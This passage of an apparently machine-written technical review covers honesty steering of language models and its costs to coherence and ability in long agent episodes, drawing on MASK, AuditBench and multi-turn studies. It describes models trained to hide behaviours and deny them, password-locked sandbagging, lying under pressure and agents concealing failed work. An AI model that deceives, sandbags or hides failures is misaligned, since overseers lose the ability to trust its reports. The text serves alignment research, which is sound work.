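# Coherence and task-performance costs of honesty steering in long agent episodes

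## Honesty steering and the costs it can have for an agent

Honesty steering changes a large language model's internal activations while it runs, to get it to report what it believes or knows. Researchers find a direction in those activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, and they add a multiple of that direction as the model processes text. Because the model's weights don't change, whoever runs it can switch the intervention on or off, or adjust its strength, from one word to the next. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so experimenters mostly work with models whose weights are public.

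Honesty steering is appealing for agents, which are language models that work through a task by running commands, searching and editing files. An agent may take dozens of actions and then summarise them for a person who watched none of them. If steering made the summary truthful, that person could rely on it more. However, steering can also affect text where honesty is not at issue but the agent still has to be correct, such as a file path, a sum or the closing bracket of a command.

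### Adding a direction to the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers (80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in:

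h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running total the residual stream, and later work on steering adopted the term. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because layers pass information by adding to this shared total, someone outside the model can add to it too, and every later layer will process the addition as if it came from an earlier layer.

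To steer a model, someone adds a steering vector to its activations. The simplest method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), records the activations at one layer for two prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate, and subtracts one set from the other. A single pair gives a noisy vector because the prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces the noise by using hundreds of pairs.

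An honesty vector is a steering vector meant to make a model report what it believes or knows. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built theirs from 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, gives the model a role and describes a specific failure from an earlier session, such as a security hole missed in a code review. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, and the model answers the affected user under both. The researchers average the residual stream over each answer's tokens at a given layer, then fit a logistic regression, a classifier that finds the flat boundary that best separates the honest averages from the dishonest ones. The steering direction is perpendicular to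 this boundary. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, instead record the activation at the last token of each honest and dishonest prompt, subtract within pairs, and keep the main axis of the differences.

With the vector v in hand, the basic operation at the chosen layer is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream for a token, h′ is its value after steering, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of steering (its unit differs between studies). Suppose that dishonest answers average 2 along the honesty direction and honest answers average 6. In the scaling used by Herbster and colleagues, v is then 4 units long, and α = 1 moves a token from 2 to 6. It also moves a token already at 6 out to 10, further than honest text normally lies. This is uniform steering, which adds the same amount to every steered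 token, wherever it starts along the honesty direction. Gated steering changes only tokens on the wrong side of a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it would leave the token at 6 unchanged.

### Honesty and accuracy

An honesty vector is meant to make a model say what it believes, not to make its beliefs more accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. Inaccuracy is holding a false belief. The paper uses the belief that the Great Wall of China served mainly symbolic purposes as an illustration. A model that holds this belief and states it is honest but wrong. A model that has the history right is lying if it calls the wall symbolic because its instructions push it to, even though its belief is accurate.

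Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute over whether language models have beliefs in the human sense by defining a belief as the answer a model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and compare the result with what the model writes under pressure. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test that rewards correct answers can therefore give a model a higher honesty score just because it knows more.

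MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, not omissions or evasive answers, whereas Herbster and colleagues count an omitted failure as dishonest. Steering that makes a model too incoherent to commit to an answer could therefore raise its MASK honesty score, which is one reason to measure ability alongside honesty. Steering with an honesty vector can also lower the score. When Góral and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at a single layer, its MASK score fell from 27.0 to 24.4.

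An agent often works with facts that could not have been in its training data, such as a failed test or a missing file that it learns about from a tool's output. Honesty has to cover these facts too, so the working definition is that the model's statements do not contradict its beliefs or the information in its context. If a log file is wrong, an agent that faithfully repeats it is honest but inaccurate.

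### An agent episode

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a directory, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the model's reasoning, the call and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. One round of reasoning, tool call and tool result is a step, and the whole task is an episode. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bolin also points out that an agent's main product is often the code it has changed, so the closing message is a report on that work.

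An agent might be asked to migrate 80,000 customer records to a new database. At step 9 it runs the migration script, and the tool result shows that the script stopped with 19,000 records missing. For the next thirty steps the agent reads logs and tries repairs, without success. At step 40 it has to report to the person who gave it the task. This resembles the training scenarios of Herbster and colleagues, in which a model answers for a failure. The large difference is that their model is told about the failure in its system prompt, while the migration agent has to find it in a tool result from thirty-one steps earlier. That result may no longer be in the agent's history. When a Codex history grows past a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter version, and the agent can then report only what the shorter version contains.

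The model handles this growing text in two phases. In prefill, it processes text already in the context, many tokens at a time. In decoding, it generates new tokens one at a time. For every token processed, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector, which the attention mechanism uses when processing later tokens. These vectors make up the key-value cache, which saves the model from recomputing the whole history for each new token. The phases alternate in an agent episode, since the model prefills each tool result and then decodes its reasoning and next call. Anyone steering an agent has to decide which of these tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues offer a choice between steering all tokens, including the prompt, and steering only generated tokens. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) steers a different trait, starting at the first tool result. The choice has lasting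 effects because steering at one layer changes the keys and values that the layers above it store. As long as the cache survives, steering at step 9 can still affect how the model processes tokens at step 40.

### Four kinds of cost

A cost here means how much worse the agent does with steering than without it on the same task. The migration agent may well lose records without steering, so only the extra losses in steered runs count as a cost of steering.

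Less fluent text is the easiest cost to notice. The report at step 40 might repeat sentences or drift off topic, and so might the notes the agent writes for itself along the way. Researchers usually measure this with a coherence score, for which another language model rates how fluent and well organised a text is. The score does not measure whether the text is true. When Herbster and colleagues had a judge score unsteered answers from Llama-3.3-70B for coherence, answers given under instructions to be honest scored 95 out of 100, and answers given under instructions to deceive scored 94.

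An agent's reasoning can get worse while its prose stays clear. For example, at step 10 the agent might read a log showing duplicate customer numbers and conclude that the disk was full. It would then work on the wrong fault for thirty steps. Its final report could honestly state this mistaken belief, so a test that measured only honesty would not detect the error.

An agent can make a tool call that fails, or it can choose badly which calls to make, and only the failed calls are easy to count. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) scores a call as 1 if the tool is among those available and the execution succeeds, and as 0 otherwise, then averages over all calls. If the migration agent calls a restore tool that does not exist, or leaves a bracket out of its arguments, this measure should catch the error. It does not catch a well-formed call to delete the old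 database before checking the new one, or a call that the agent should have made but did not. As an example of missing calls, a small agent without steering in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) used its search tool on almost none of one set of questions, even though it answered only 29% of them correctly.

Lower task success is the problem that ultimately affects the user. In the migration, it means fewer records end up where they belong. The other problems don't always lead to it, since an agent can make three malformed calls, correct them and finish the job. An agent can also fail without them, by writing fluently and making only valid calls but still losing the data.

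Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, supply a framework for asking what else a steering vector changes besides its target. They call the property specificity and divide it into three:

- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps behaviours that lie close to the target.
- Robust specificity: the model keeps those neighbouring behaviours when the inputs change in kind, for instance under attack.

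For each kind of specificity, Goyal and Daumé compute Δ = m(M′) − m(M), where m is some measure, M is the original model and M′ is the steered one. Fluency is only half of general specificity, but five of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they survey tested general specificity through coherence alone, and four did not test it at all. Two examined control specificity, and none examined robustness.

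Their own experiment shows how much a fluency check can miss, though the researchers steered overrefusal, a model's habit of declining harmless requests, rather than honesty. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector made by subtracting average activations raised compliance with harmless requests from 0.84 to 0.92. The fluency measure hardly changed, from −3.84 to −3.88, but safety on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93. When they preceded these harmful requests with a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards, safety was 0.55 without steering and 0.27 with it.

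For the migration agent, general specificity covers its reasoning and tool calls as well as its prose. Herbster and colleagues found losses on general benchmarks under uniform honesty steering. Control specificity would concern behaviour close to honesty, such as keeping a database password out of the report while disclosing the failure, or not confessing to faults that never occurred. Robustness is perhaps the hardest to confirm. Goyal and Daumé tested it with jailbreaks, but forty steps of logs and shell output also differ greatly from the short exchanges used to produce an honesty vector, so good behaviour in short exchanges is weak evidence about behaviour in long episodes.

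Researchers have tested honesty vectors in conversations and in a multi-agent game. They have also steered tool-using agents, but with vectors for other traits, such as how often an agent calls its tools. No published experiment appears to have applied an honesty vector throughout a long tool-using episode and reported task success step by step.

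## One honesty vector in two open models: honesty gained and ability lost

The most detailed figures on how much honesty steering reduces coherence and ability come from single questions and answers, not from agents. Herbster and colleagues used the same method to extract an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and another from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They applied each vector in three ways and measured honesty, coherence and general ability at the same settings, so readers can compare each gain in honesty with any loss of coherence or ability.

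### A test of disclosure

The researchers test the vector on 112 new scenarios of the same kind as the 50 used to create it. The model runs under the dishonest system prompt, so steering has to overcome the instruction to deflect. A written record lists what an honest answer must disclose.

A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, reads the record, the question and the answer, and scores honesty from 0 to 100. A score below 15 means confident deception, 60 to 75 means partial disclosure, and 90 or more means full disclosure. The judge scores coherence separately, and 85 or more counts as highly coherent. Every scenario contains a real failure, so a model that confessed to everything, including faults it never committed, would score well.

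On Llama, logistic regression finds nearly the same honesty direction as subtracting the average dishonest activation from the average honest one. The cosine similarity between the two directions, averaged over layers, is 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where 1 would mean they were identical. Honest and dishonest answers overlap more in Qwen's activations, and logistic regression turns its boundary to separate them better. Logistic regression also provides a threshold between honest and dishonest activations, which the two gated methods need and subtraction doesn't provide.

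### Three ways to apply the direction

Let v̂ be the honesty direction scaled to length 1, and let ρ be a token's position along it. The honest training answers have an average position μ⁺ and a standard deviation σ⁺, and the classifier's threshold is m. The three methods change the residual stream h as follows:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC): h′ = h + αv, for every token
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP): h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, with s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺
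- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP): h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

SwFC is uniform steering, while StTP and StMP are gated. StTP moves every token below the threshold to the same target position s. StMP reflects each such token across the threshold, and α scales the reflection.

Take the invented numbers from before, with dishonest answers averaging 2 along the honesty direction, honest answers averaging 6, and a threshold of 4. Add a standard deviation of 0.25 for the honest answers, and use the coefficients that Herbster and colleagues settled on for Llama, which are 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. A token at position 2 then moves as follows:

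- SwFC adds four times the gap of 4 and takes it to 2 + 16 = 18.
- StTP takes it to the target, 6 + 36 × 0.25 = 15.
- StMP takes it to 2 + 2 × 4 × (4 − 2) = 18.

For this token there is little to choose between the methods. They come apart on tokens that need less correction:

| Position before steering | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (typical of dishonest answers) | 18 | 15 | 18 |
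| 3.8 (just below the threshold) | 19.8 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 6 (typical of honest answers) | 22 | 6 | 6 |

All three coefficients push far past the region where honest answers lie. A target 36 standard deviations above the honest average is less extreme than it looks, because σ⁺ measures the spread of averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens do. In the real runs on Llama, the gated methods moved the activations of the first 50 generated tokens about a third as far along the honesty direction as SwFC did.

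### Honesty and coherence scores

The researchers tried every layer of both models and found the best results at layer 26 of 80 on Llama and layer 32 of 64 on Qwen. The table gives the average scores at those layers. All the steered rows use the dishonest system prompt.

| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
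| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| SwFC, all tokens | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| StTP, all tokens | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| StMP, all tokens | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |
| SwFC, generated tokens only | 38 | 91 | 45 | 91 |
| StTP, generated tokens only | 42 | 89 | 47 | 92 |
| StMP, generated tokens only | 42 | 91 | 39 | 93 |

On Llama, the dishonest prompt lowers honesty by 69 points. SwFC restores 51 of those points, StTP 53 and StMP 38. All three methods lower coherence by 5 to 7 points compared with the unsteered model under the same prompt, but their coherence scores stay within the judge's top band.

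An average of 75 is at the upper edge of partial disclosure, but it probably doesn't describe a typical answer. Herbster and colleagues give an uncertainty of 2.9 points on that average. If this is a standard error over the 112 scenarios, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 31 points. Many steered answers must then have disclosed nearly everything while others still concealed most of it, and someone relying on a single report couldn't tell from the average which kind they had.

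The methods differ much more on Qwen, where SwFC reaches 80, StTP 66 and StMP 54. The researchers' summary that gated steering restores honesty about as well as uniform steering therefore fits Llama's StTP result but not the Qwen results.

The choice of layer matters a great deal, and there is no obvious shortcut for finding the best one. On Llama, honest and dishonest activations are furthest apart around layer 32, somewhat later than the layer where steering works best. To check the judge, the researchers used a separate embedding model to compare the sentences of steered answers with those of answers given under the honest prompt. Similarity peaked at layers 23 to 26, which is consistent with the judge's scores. They also ran a tournament of paired answers, which ranked the coefficients in much the same order as the scores had. This is weaker support because the same judge model picked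 the winners.

Steering only the generated tokens removes most of the benefit. Under SwFC on Llama, the gain shrinks from 51 points to 14. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deflect before the model writes its first word. If that is right, more of the measured effect comes from changing how the model processes its instructions than from changing how it writes its answer.

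Steering adds almost no computing time. When handling one request at a time, Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering.

### Ability on ordinary questions

The scores so far come from answers to pointed questions about a concealed failure. To test ordinary questions, the researchers ran three standard benchmarks at the same settings, steering all tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to the same requests, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss.

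These are the results on Llama under honesty steering, with the gain in honesty beside them:

| Method | Honesty gained | Coherence | MMLU accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 94 | 82.2 | 50% |
| SwFC | 51 | 89 | about 69 | about 9% |
| StTP | 53 | 87 | 65.8 | about 9% |
| StMP | 38 | 89 | 78.9 | about 42% |

StTP loses about 16 points on MMLU, taking Llama from 18 wrong answers in 100 to 34, while SwFC loses about 13 points and StMP about 3. On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the unsteered model about nine times in ten under both SwFC and StTP. StMP did better but still lost to it overall, with a 42% win rate. The order is the same on MT-Bench, where StMP scores close to the unsteered model and the other two score lower. StMP loses the least ability of the three, but it also gains the least honesty.

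The StTP result counts against the paper's general claim that gated methods preserve ability better than uniform steering. Gating is supposed to protect text that needs no correction. It fails to do so on Llama because the threshold separates honest from dishonest answers about a failure, and exam questions and recipe requests are neither. Herbster and colleagues found that the activations for such neutral text fall below or around the threshold, so StTP treats many of them as dishonest and moves each one to the distant target.

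The earlier table shows why this hurts StTP so much more than StMP. A neutral token at position 3.8 is 0.2 short of the threshold, and StTP moves it by 11.2, while StMP moves it by 1.6. With StTP, a tiny difference in position can mean a very large change instead of none, whereas StMP's correction shrinks to zero as a token approaches the threshold. A badly placed threshold therefore does much less damage under StMP.

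StTP does not have this problem on Qwen, where its MMLU accuracy under honesty steering stays within about 0.6 points of the unsteered model and the other benchmarks barely move. The researchers conclude that the loss on Llama comes from where that model's threshold falls, not from StTP itself. That seems right, but a new model would have to be tested to see whether it has the same problem. The case for gating honesty steering is also weaker on Qwen, because uniform steering gained far more honesty there, and the MMLU loss the researchers describe for uniform steering at its chosen setting occurred with compassion steering.

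Results from the same methods with other vectors also point to the threshold. When the researchers steered Llama towards compassion, StTP lost 4 points on MMLU, SwFC about 7 and StMP almost none. When they steered it away from toxicity, both gated methods kept an AlpacaEval win rate of 44% or more at every coefficient, while SwFC fell to 6% at the coefficient it needed. Uniform steering reduced Llama's performance for all three traits, but StTP caused a large loss only for honesty.

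The Llama results also show that a coherence score can miss a loss of ability. StTP met the researchers' requirement of keeping at least 90% of the model's coherence under the honest prompt, but the model answered nearly twice as many exam questions wrongly. The coherence check missed this partly because it does not test whether answers are right. The judge also scored coherence only on answers about concealed failures, while the damage appeared on neutral questions that were not used to choose the settings. Most of what an agent reads, such as logs and source code, is also unrelated to confessing or concealing, so this kind of check would not cover it either.

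The researchers steered all tokens in every benchmark run. Steering only the generated tokens changes fewer activations and might do less harm, but they did not measure this.

### Scores on MASK

The disclosure scenarios resemble the ones that produced the vector. MASK does not, since its prompts put pressure on a model to contradict facts it knows. At the settings already chosen, honesty on MASK rose as follows:

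| Model | No steering | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

The gains were largest where the model already knew the relevant fact or had it in the prompt, and smaller where the prompt asked for invented statistics. They make it unlikely that the vector only triggers confessions. (The researchers also tried it over several turns of conversation and in a game of deception.)

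StTP on Llama had the best MASK score and also lost the most on MMLU. These results are compatible because Ren and colleagues score honesty separately from accuracy. If steering damages a model's knowledge and the model sincerely reports a wrong answer, its MASK score does not fall.

The vector extracted from the original Llama still worked after the researchers trained the model on risky financial advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions too. The training lowered Llama's MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the vector raised it to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP. The honesty direction therefore seems to survive some retraining. Steering only partly reversed the other bad behaviour. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7% after the training, and steering reduced it to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP.

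### Spreading the push over many layers

Herbster and colleagues add their vector at one layer. Góral and colleagues asked whether it would be better to spread the push over the depth of the network. They compute a separate honesty direction for each layer and give each layer its own strength, following a bell curve:

α(layer) = exp(−(layer − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the layer at the center of the curve and σ sets the curve's width (both are unrelated to the μ⁺ and σ⁺ above). In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 get 0.14. The reasoning is that the middle and later layers represent meanings more distinctly, so steering should have more effect there.

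They tested seven open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B, and scored them on MASK. Four of the results show the range:

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | – | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Single-layer steering made both of these Qwen models less honest, while bell-curve steering made them more honest. On Mistral, single-layer steering did better by a wide margin. Bell-curve steering beat single-layer steering on six of the seven models according to the abstract, but on five according to the conclusion.

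The researchers tested whether the shape of the curve matters, and not just the total amount of steering, by spreading the same total in other ways on two of the models: at random, evenly over all layers, or evenly over a band around the best single layer. The bell curve gave the highest honesty on both. But they tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, so part of each score comes from questions used to choose the settings.

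The study also did not measure coherence, knowledge or reasoning, which is a larger gap for judging whether steering reduces ability. The MASK score alone does not show whether the 17-point honesty gain on Llama-3.1-8B came with no loss of ability or with as large a loss as StTP caused on the larger Llama.

### Whether prompting and fine-tuning work better

Other researchers have had much less success with honesty vectors. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights). Working at Anthropic with Claude models, they built five settings in which a model says things it appears to know are false. In one, Claude gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose.

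Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on examples of honest answers to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65%. Honesty steering also helped, but less than these simpler methods. The researchers extracted their vector from one pair of texts, in which a model with harmful instructions either confesses to having them or denies it. They added the vector at a middle layer and tried a few coefficients between 1 and 2.

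Part of the difference from the MASK results above may come from how honesty was scored. In two of the five settings, Wang and colleagues infer honesty from correct answers. Suppose the original model gets 90% of its attempts at a question right when nothing pushes it to lie. The steered model then counts as honest on that question only if it gets at least 70% right under pressure. If steering made it worse at the task and it got only 65% right, it would count as dishonest even if it had answered as well as it could. MASK doesn't penalise lost ability, so a method with the side effects of SwFC or StTP on Llama would look better on MASK than in these two settings.

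There is some evidence that steering reduced ability in these experiments. Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own earlier statements were false. The score is the chance that a model rates a random lie as more suspect than a random truthful statement, so guessing gives 0.5. Unsteered models averaged 0.82, while steered models averaged 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

They also tried adding random noise to a middle layer instead of an honesty vector. In most settings, this did not improve honesty. It worked extremely well in one setting, where a Claude model had been trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. A disturbance unrelated to honesty can therefore sometimes raise an honesty score, which is a reason to test any honesty vector against a matched random vector. Neither Herbster and colleagues nor Góral and colleagues describe such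 a test.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report a second negative result in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. A separate language model, acting as an investigator agent, questioned each version and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 22.3% when it could also see honesty-steered answers.

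The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that they did not have, and the investigator wasted its effort on these false leads. This is the kind of error that the 112 disclosure scenarios cannot detect. An agent that invents faults in its final report would also send its user looking for problems that don't exist. (In these experiments only the model under questioning was steered. The investigator, which used the tools, was not.)

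Herbster and colleagues reply that much of the gap comes from the quality of the vector and the choice of layer. They point to MASK, where they cut the rate of dishonest answers by 60%, compared with 15% for steering in Anthropic's study. The two studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues used only two of MASK's six categories. But Herbster and colleagues saw their largest gains in those two, so the choice of categories probably doesn't explain the difference.

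AuditBench allows a closer comparison, because its hidden-behaviour models are built on the same Llama. Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator their own vector and tested it on the half of the models that had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it. The investigator succeeded in 83 to 91% of runs, compared with 42 to 44% without steering. They reported a success rate of 35 to 39% with the original honesty tool on these models. Figures from Sheshadri and colleagues imply about 29% for some of these models, but on either account the original tool made the investigator less successful.

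This is good evidence that the original tool was a poor example of honesty steering. The reason is harder to identify because the two tools differ in several ways. The original used Anthropic's single pair of texts and uniform steering at layer 40, while the new one used 50 scenarios and gated steering at layer 26. The layer is a plausible cause, since steering worked best on Llama between layers 23 and 32. But nobody has reported a run with the old pair at layer 26 or the new vector at layer 40, and Herbster and colleagues do not report uniform steering on AuditBench.

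The reply also does not show whether steering works better than fine-tuning or prompting, because Herbster and colleagues did not fine-tune a model for honesty or add a request for honesty to the dishonest prompt. Their honest prompt scored 93 on Llama, against 77 for the best steering, but it replaced the instruction to deflect, so its score doesn't measure how well prompting counteracts that instruction.

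Góral and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on two small models, and steering did better. However, they fine-tuned the models to reproduce the same honest and dishonest activation patterns that their vectors came from. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on honest answers, but they warn that steering might have done better with more development. A direct comparison would need to test a well-made vector, honest-answer fine-tuning and honesty prompts on the same model, and measure ability for all three.

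## Holding a vector through conversations of up to twenty turns

Most of the scores so far come from single replies. In an agent episode, steering would have to last for dozens of steps while the model keeps rereading text it wrote under steering. Herbster and colleagues steered players towards honesty in a multi-turn game of deception, but reported only which side won. Turn-by-turn scores come from conversations, where the model uses no tools but does work from its own earlier output.

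As a conversation gets longer, the trait can fade, and a model that admitted its failure at turn 1 may be evading questions again by turn 5. The text can also become repetitive or nonsensical, even if the trait stays just as strong.

### Honesty over five turns

Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of a model, playing the assistant, talk to an unsteered copy of the same model, playing the user. The assistant's system prompt told it to admit as little as possible. In each of 20 scenarios, the assistant is responsible for a failure with several parts, and the user asks about one concealed part per turn for five turns, pressing harder whenever the assistant plays something down or leaves it out. Some scenarios are software incidents, such as publishing a live key to a company's cloud account in a public code repository. Others are well-known scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions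 tests. The researchers kept the layer and coefficients from their single-reply tests and steered all tokens.

On Llama-3.3-70B, honesty and coherence both held for all five turns under uniform steering (SwFC) and both gated methods (StTP and StMP). Both scores stayed close to those of an unsteered model with an honest prompt. The researchers describe a similarly stable trait on Qwen3.6-27B.

This result is better than the single-reply tests would suggest. In those tests, steering brought Llama's honesty to between 62 and 77, compared with 93 under the honest prompt. The narrower questions may explain part of the difference, since a user who asks about one specific part of a failure leaves the model less room to omit things. An admission also stays in the conversation, so the model would have to contradict it to start concealing the failure again. Neither effect would help much in an agent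 episode where nobody questions the agent until its final report.

The experiment also applied steering from the first turn, so it doesn't show whether an honesty vector could make a model honest after it has already lied several times in a conversation.

### Counting repetition

The three methods did differ in how much the model repeated itself. Herbster and colleagues measured this in two ways:

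- Sentence reuse is the share of sentences in a reply that closely match any sentence from an earlier turn. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.8, so a close paraphrase can count as well as an exact copy.
- Cross-turn repetition is the share of distinct 4-grams, or sequences of four consecutive words, that already appeared in an earlier turn.

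Suppose the assistant writes "I committed the key to the public repository" at turn 1 and "I committed the key on Tuesday" at turn 2. The second sentence contains three 4-grams, and one of them, "I committed the key", also occurs in the first, so cross-turn repetition at turn 2 is one in three.

Both measures rise during a conversation even without steering, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. If every reply has ten sentences and any two sentences have a 0.5% chance of matching by accident, a sentence at turn 2 has ten earlier sentences to match and about a 5% chance of matching at least one. At turn 10 it has ninety earlier sentences and about a 36% chance. It is also reasonable for replies to return to the same facts when the conversation is about a single failure. The useful comparison is therefore between steered and unsteered conversations at the same turn.

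On that comparison, StMP added almost no repetition to the honesty conversations, and its scores followed those of the unsteered model with the honest prompt. SwFC produced the most repetition, and StTP fell in between. SwFC and StMP ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval, although here the judge's coherence score did not separate them. Five turns of uniform honesty steering thus produced more repetitive text that the judge still rated as well written.

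### Compassion over ten turns

The other conversation test ran twice as long, at ten turns per conversation, but it steered compassion, not honesty. In each of the 40 conversations, Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to be dismissive, and the unsteered copy played an emotionally overwhelmed person looking for support.

All three methods restored compassion. Coherence held for the whole conversation under StTP and StMP but declined over the ten turns under SwFC. The share of repeated 4-grams within a single reply also rose under SwFC, from about 0.04 to about 0.18 by turn 9. It rose less under StTP and stayed flat under StMP. This measure compares a reply only with itself, so a longer history doesn't automatically raise it, which makes it stronger evidence of decay than the cross-turn measures. In the honesty conversations, the share stayed below 0.05 for every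 method.

These results don't establish that honesty vectors damage text less than compassion vectors. The honesty conversations stopped at turn 5, so the effect of uniform honesty steering by turn 9 is unknown. The conversations also differed in kind. A model has something new to write about when a questioner raises a new fact each turn, but it may repeat the same consoling phrases to a distressed user.

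The researchers also tracked how far the steered activations lay along the steering direction. Under SwFC, this distance was high from the start and stayed about constant across turns for both honesty and compassion. The compassion text therefore got worse even though the steering did not get stronger, a puzzle the next section takes up.

### Topics over twenty turns

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran the longest conversations that have separate scores for trait and text. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics, not towards honesty. The topics came from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can work a given concept into answers about something else. One topic was islands and geographical locations, and another was mathematical operations.

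The CCS method starts from an average difference in activations, like contrastive activation addition (CAA). It then keeps only the part that lies along directions where the target topic varies more than other topics do. This is meant to remove accidental features of the examples, such as style or length, which steering with the plain difference would introduce into the text along with the topic.

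The researchers tested each method in 30 conversations of 20 turns. After the opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only given the earlier replies. The researchers chose each method's settings using only its performance on the first reply and left them unchanged for the rest of the conversation. A judge model rated concept and fluency separately from 0 to 2, and a reply passed with a rating of 1 or more. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three.

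| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The other columns show that the interventions failed in two different ways, although the last column alone suggests that all three wore off. With a system prompt asking for the concept, the model kept writing fluently but brought up the concept less often. With CAA, the concept appeared as often at the end as at the beginning, but the model had fallen into repetition loops and only 13% of its replies were rated fluent. CCS had a milder form of the same problem as CAA, with no loss on the concept and a 15-point drop in fluency.

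CAA was a weak baseline. It got the concept into only half of the early replies, and a third of those replies already failed on fluency, so its later collapse is weak evidence about a vector that starts at a well-chosen setting. CCS is more informative because it lost fluency even though nearly all its early replies passed. The fluency standard was also lenient. A rating of 0 means that the text is incomprehensible or repetitive, and 17% of late CCS replies received it.

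CCS finished nine points ahead of the system prompt. This lead is suggestive at best, because each figure is based on 90 replies from 30 conversations, so the standard error of the difference is at least six points.

The scores also don't measure whether replies stayed relevant to the request after the first turn, which would matter for an agent. Xenos and colleagues stopped rating relevance at that point because the later questions depended on context that the judge didn't have. A reply at turn 19 could therefore have been fluent and on-concept without answering the question.

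In another part of the study, they did steer towards true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That test used single replies and measures accuracy rather than honesty.

### Two directions along the same vector

Steering with a vector can also damage text in one direction and leave it almost untouched in the other. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards either side of two value trade-offs: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for others) against power. Another model played a user who argued for the same value or the opposite one over ten turns.

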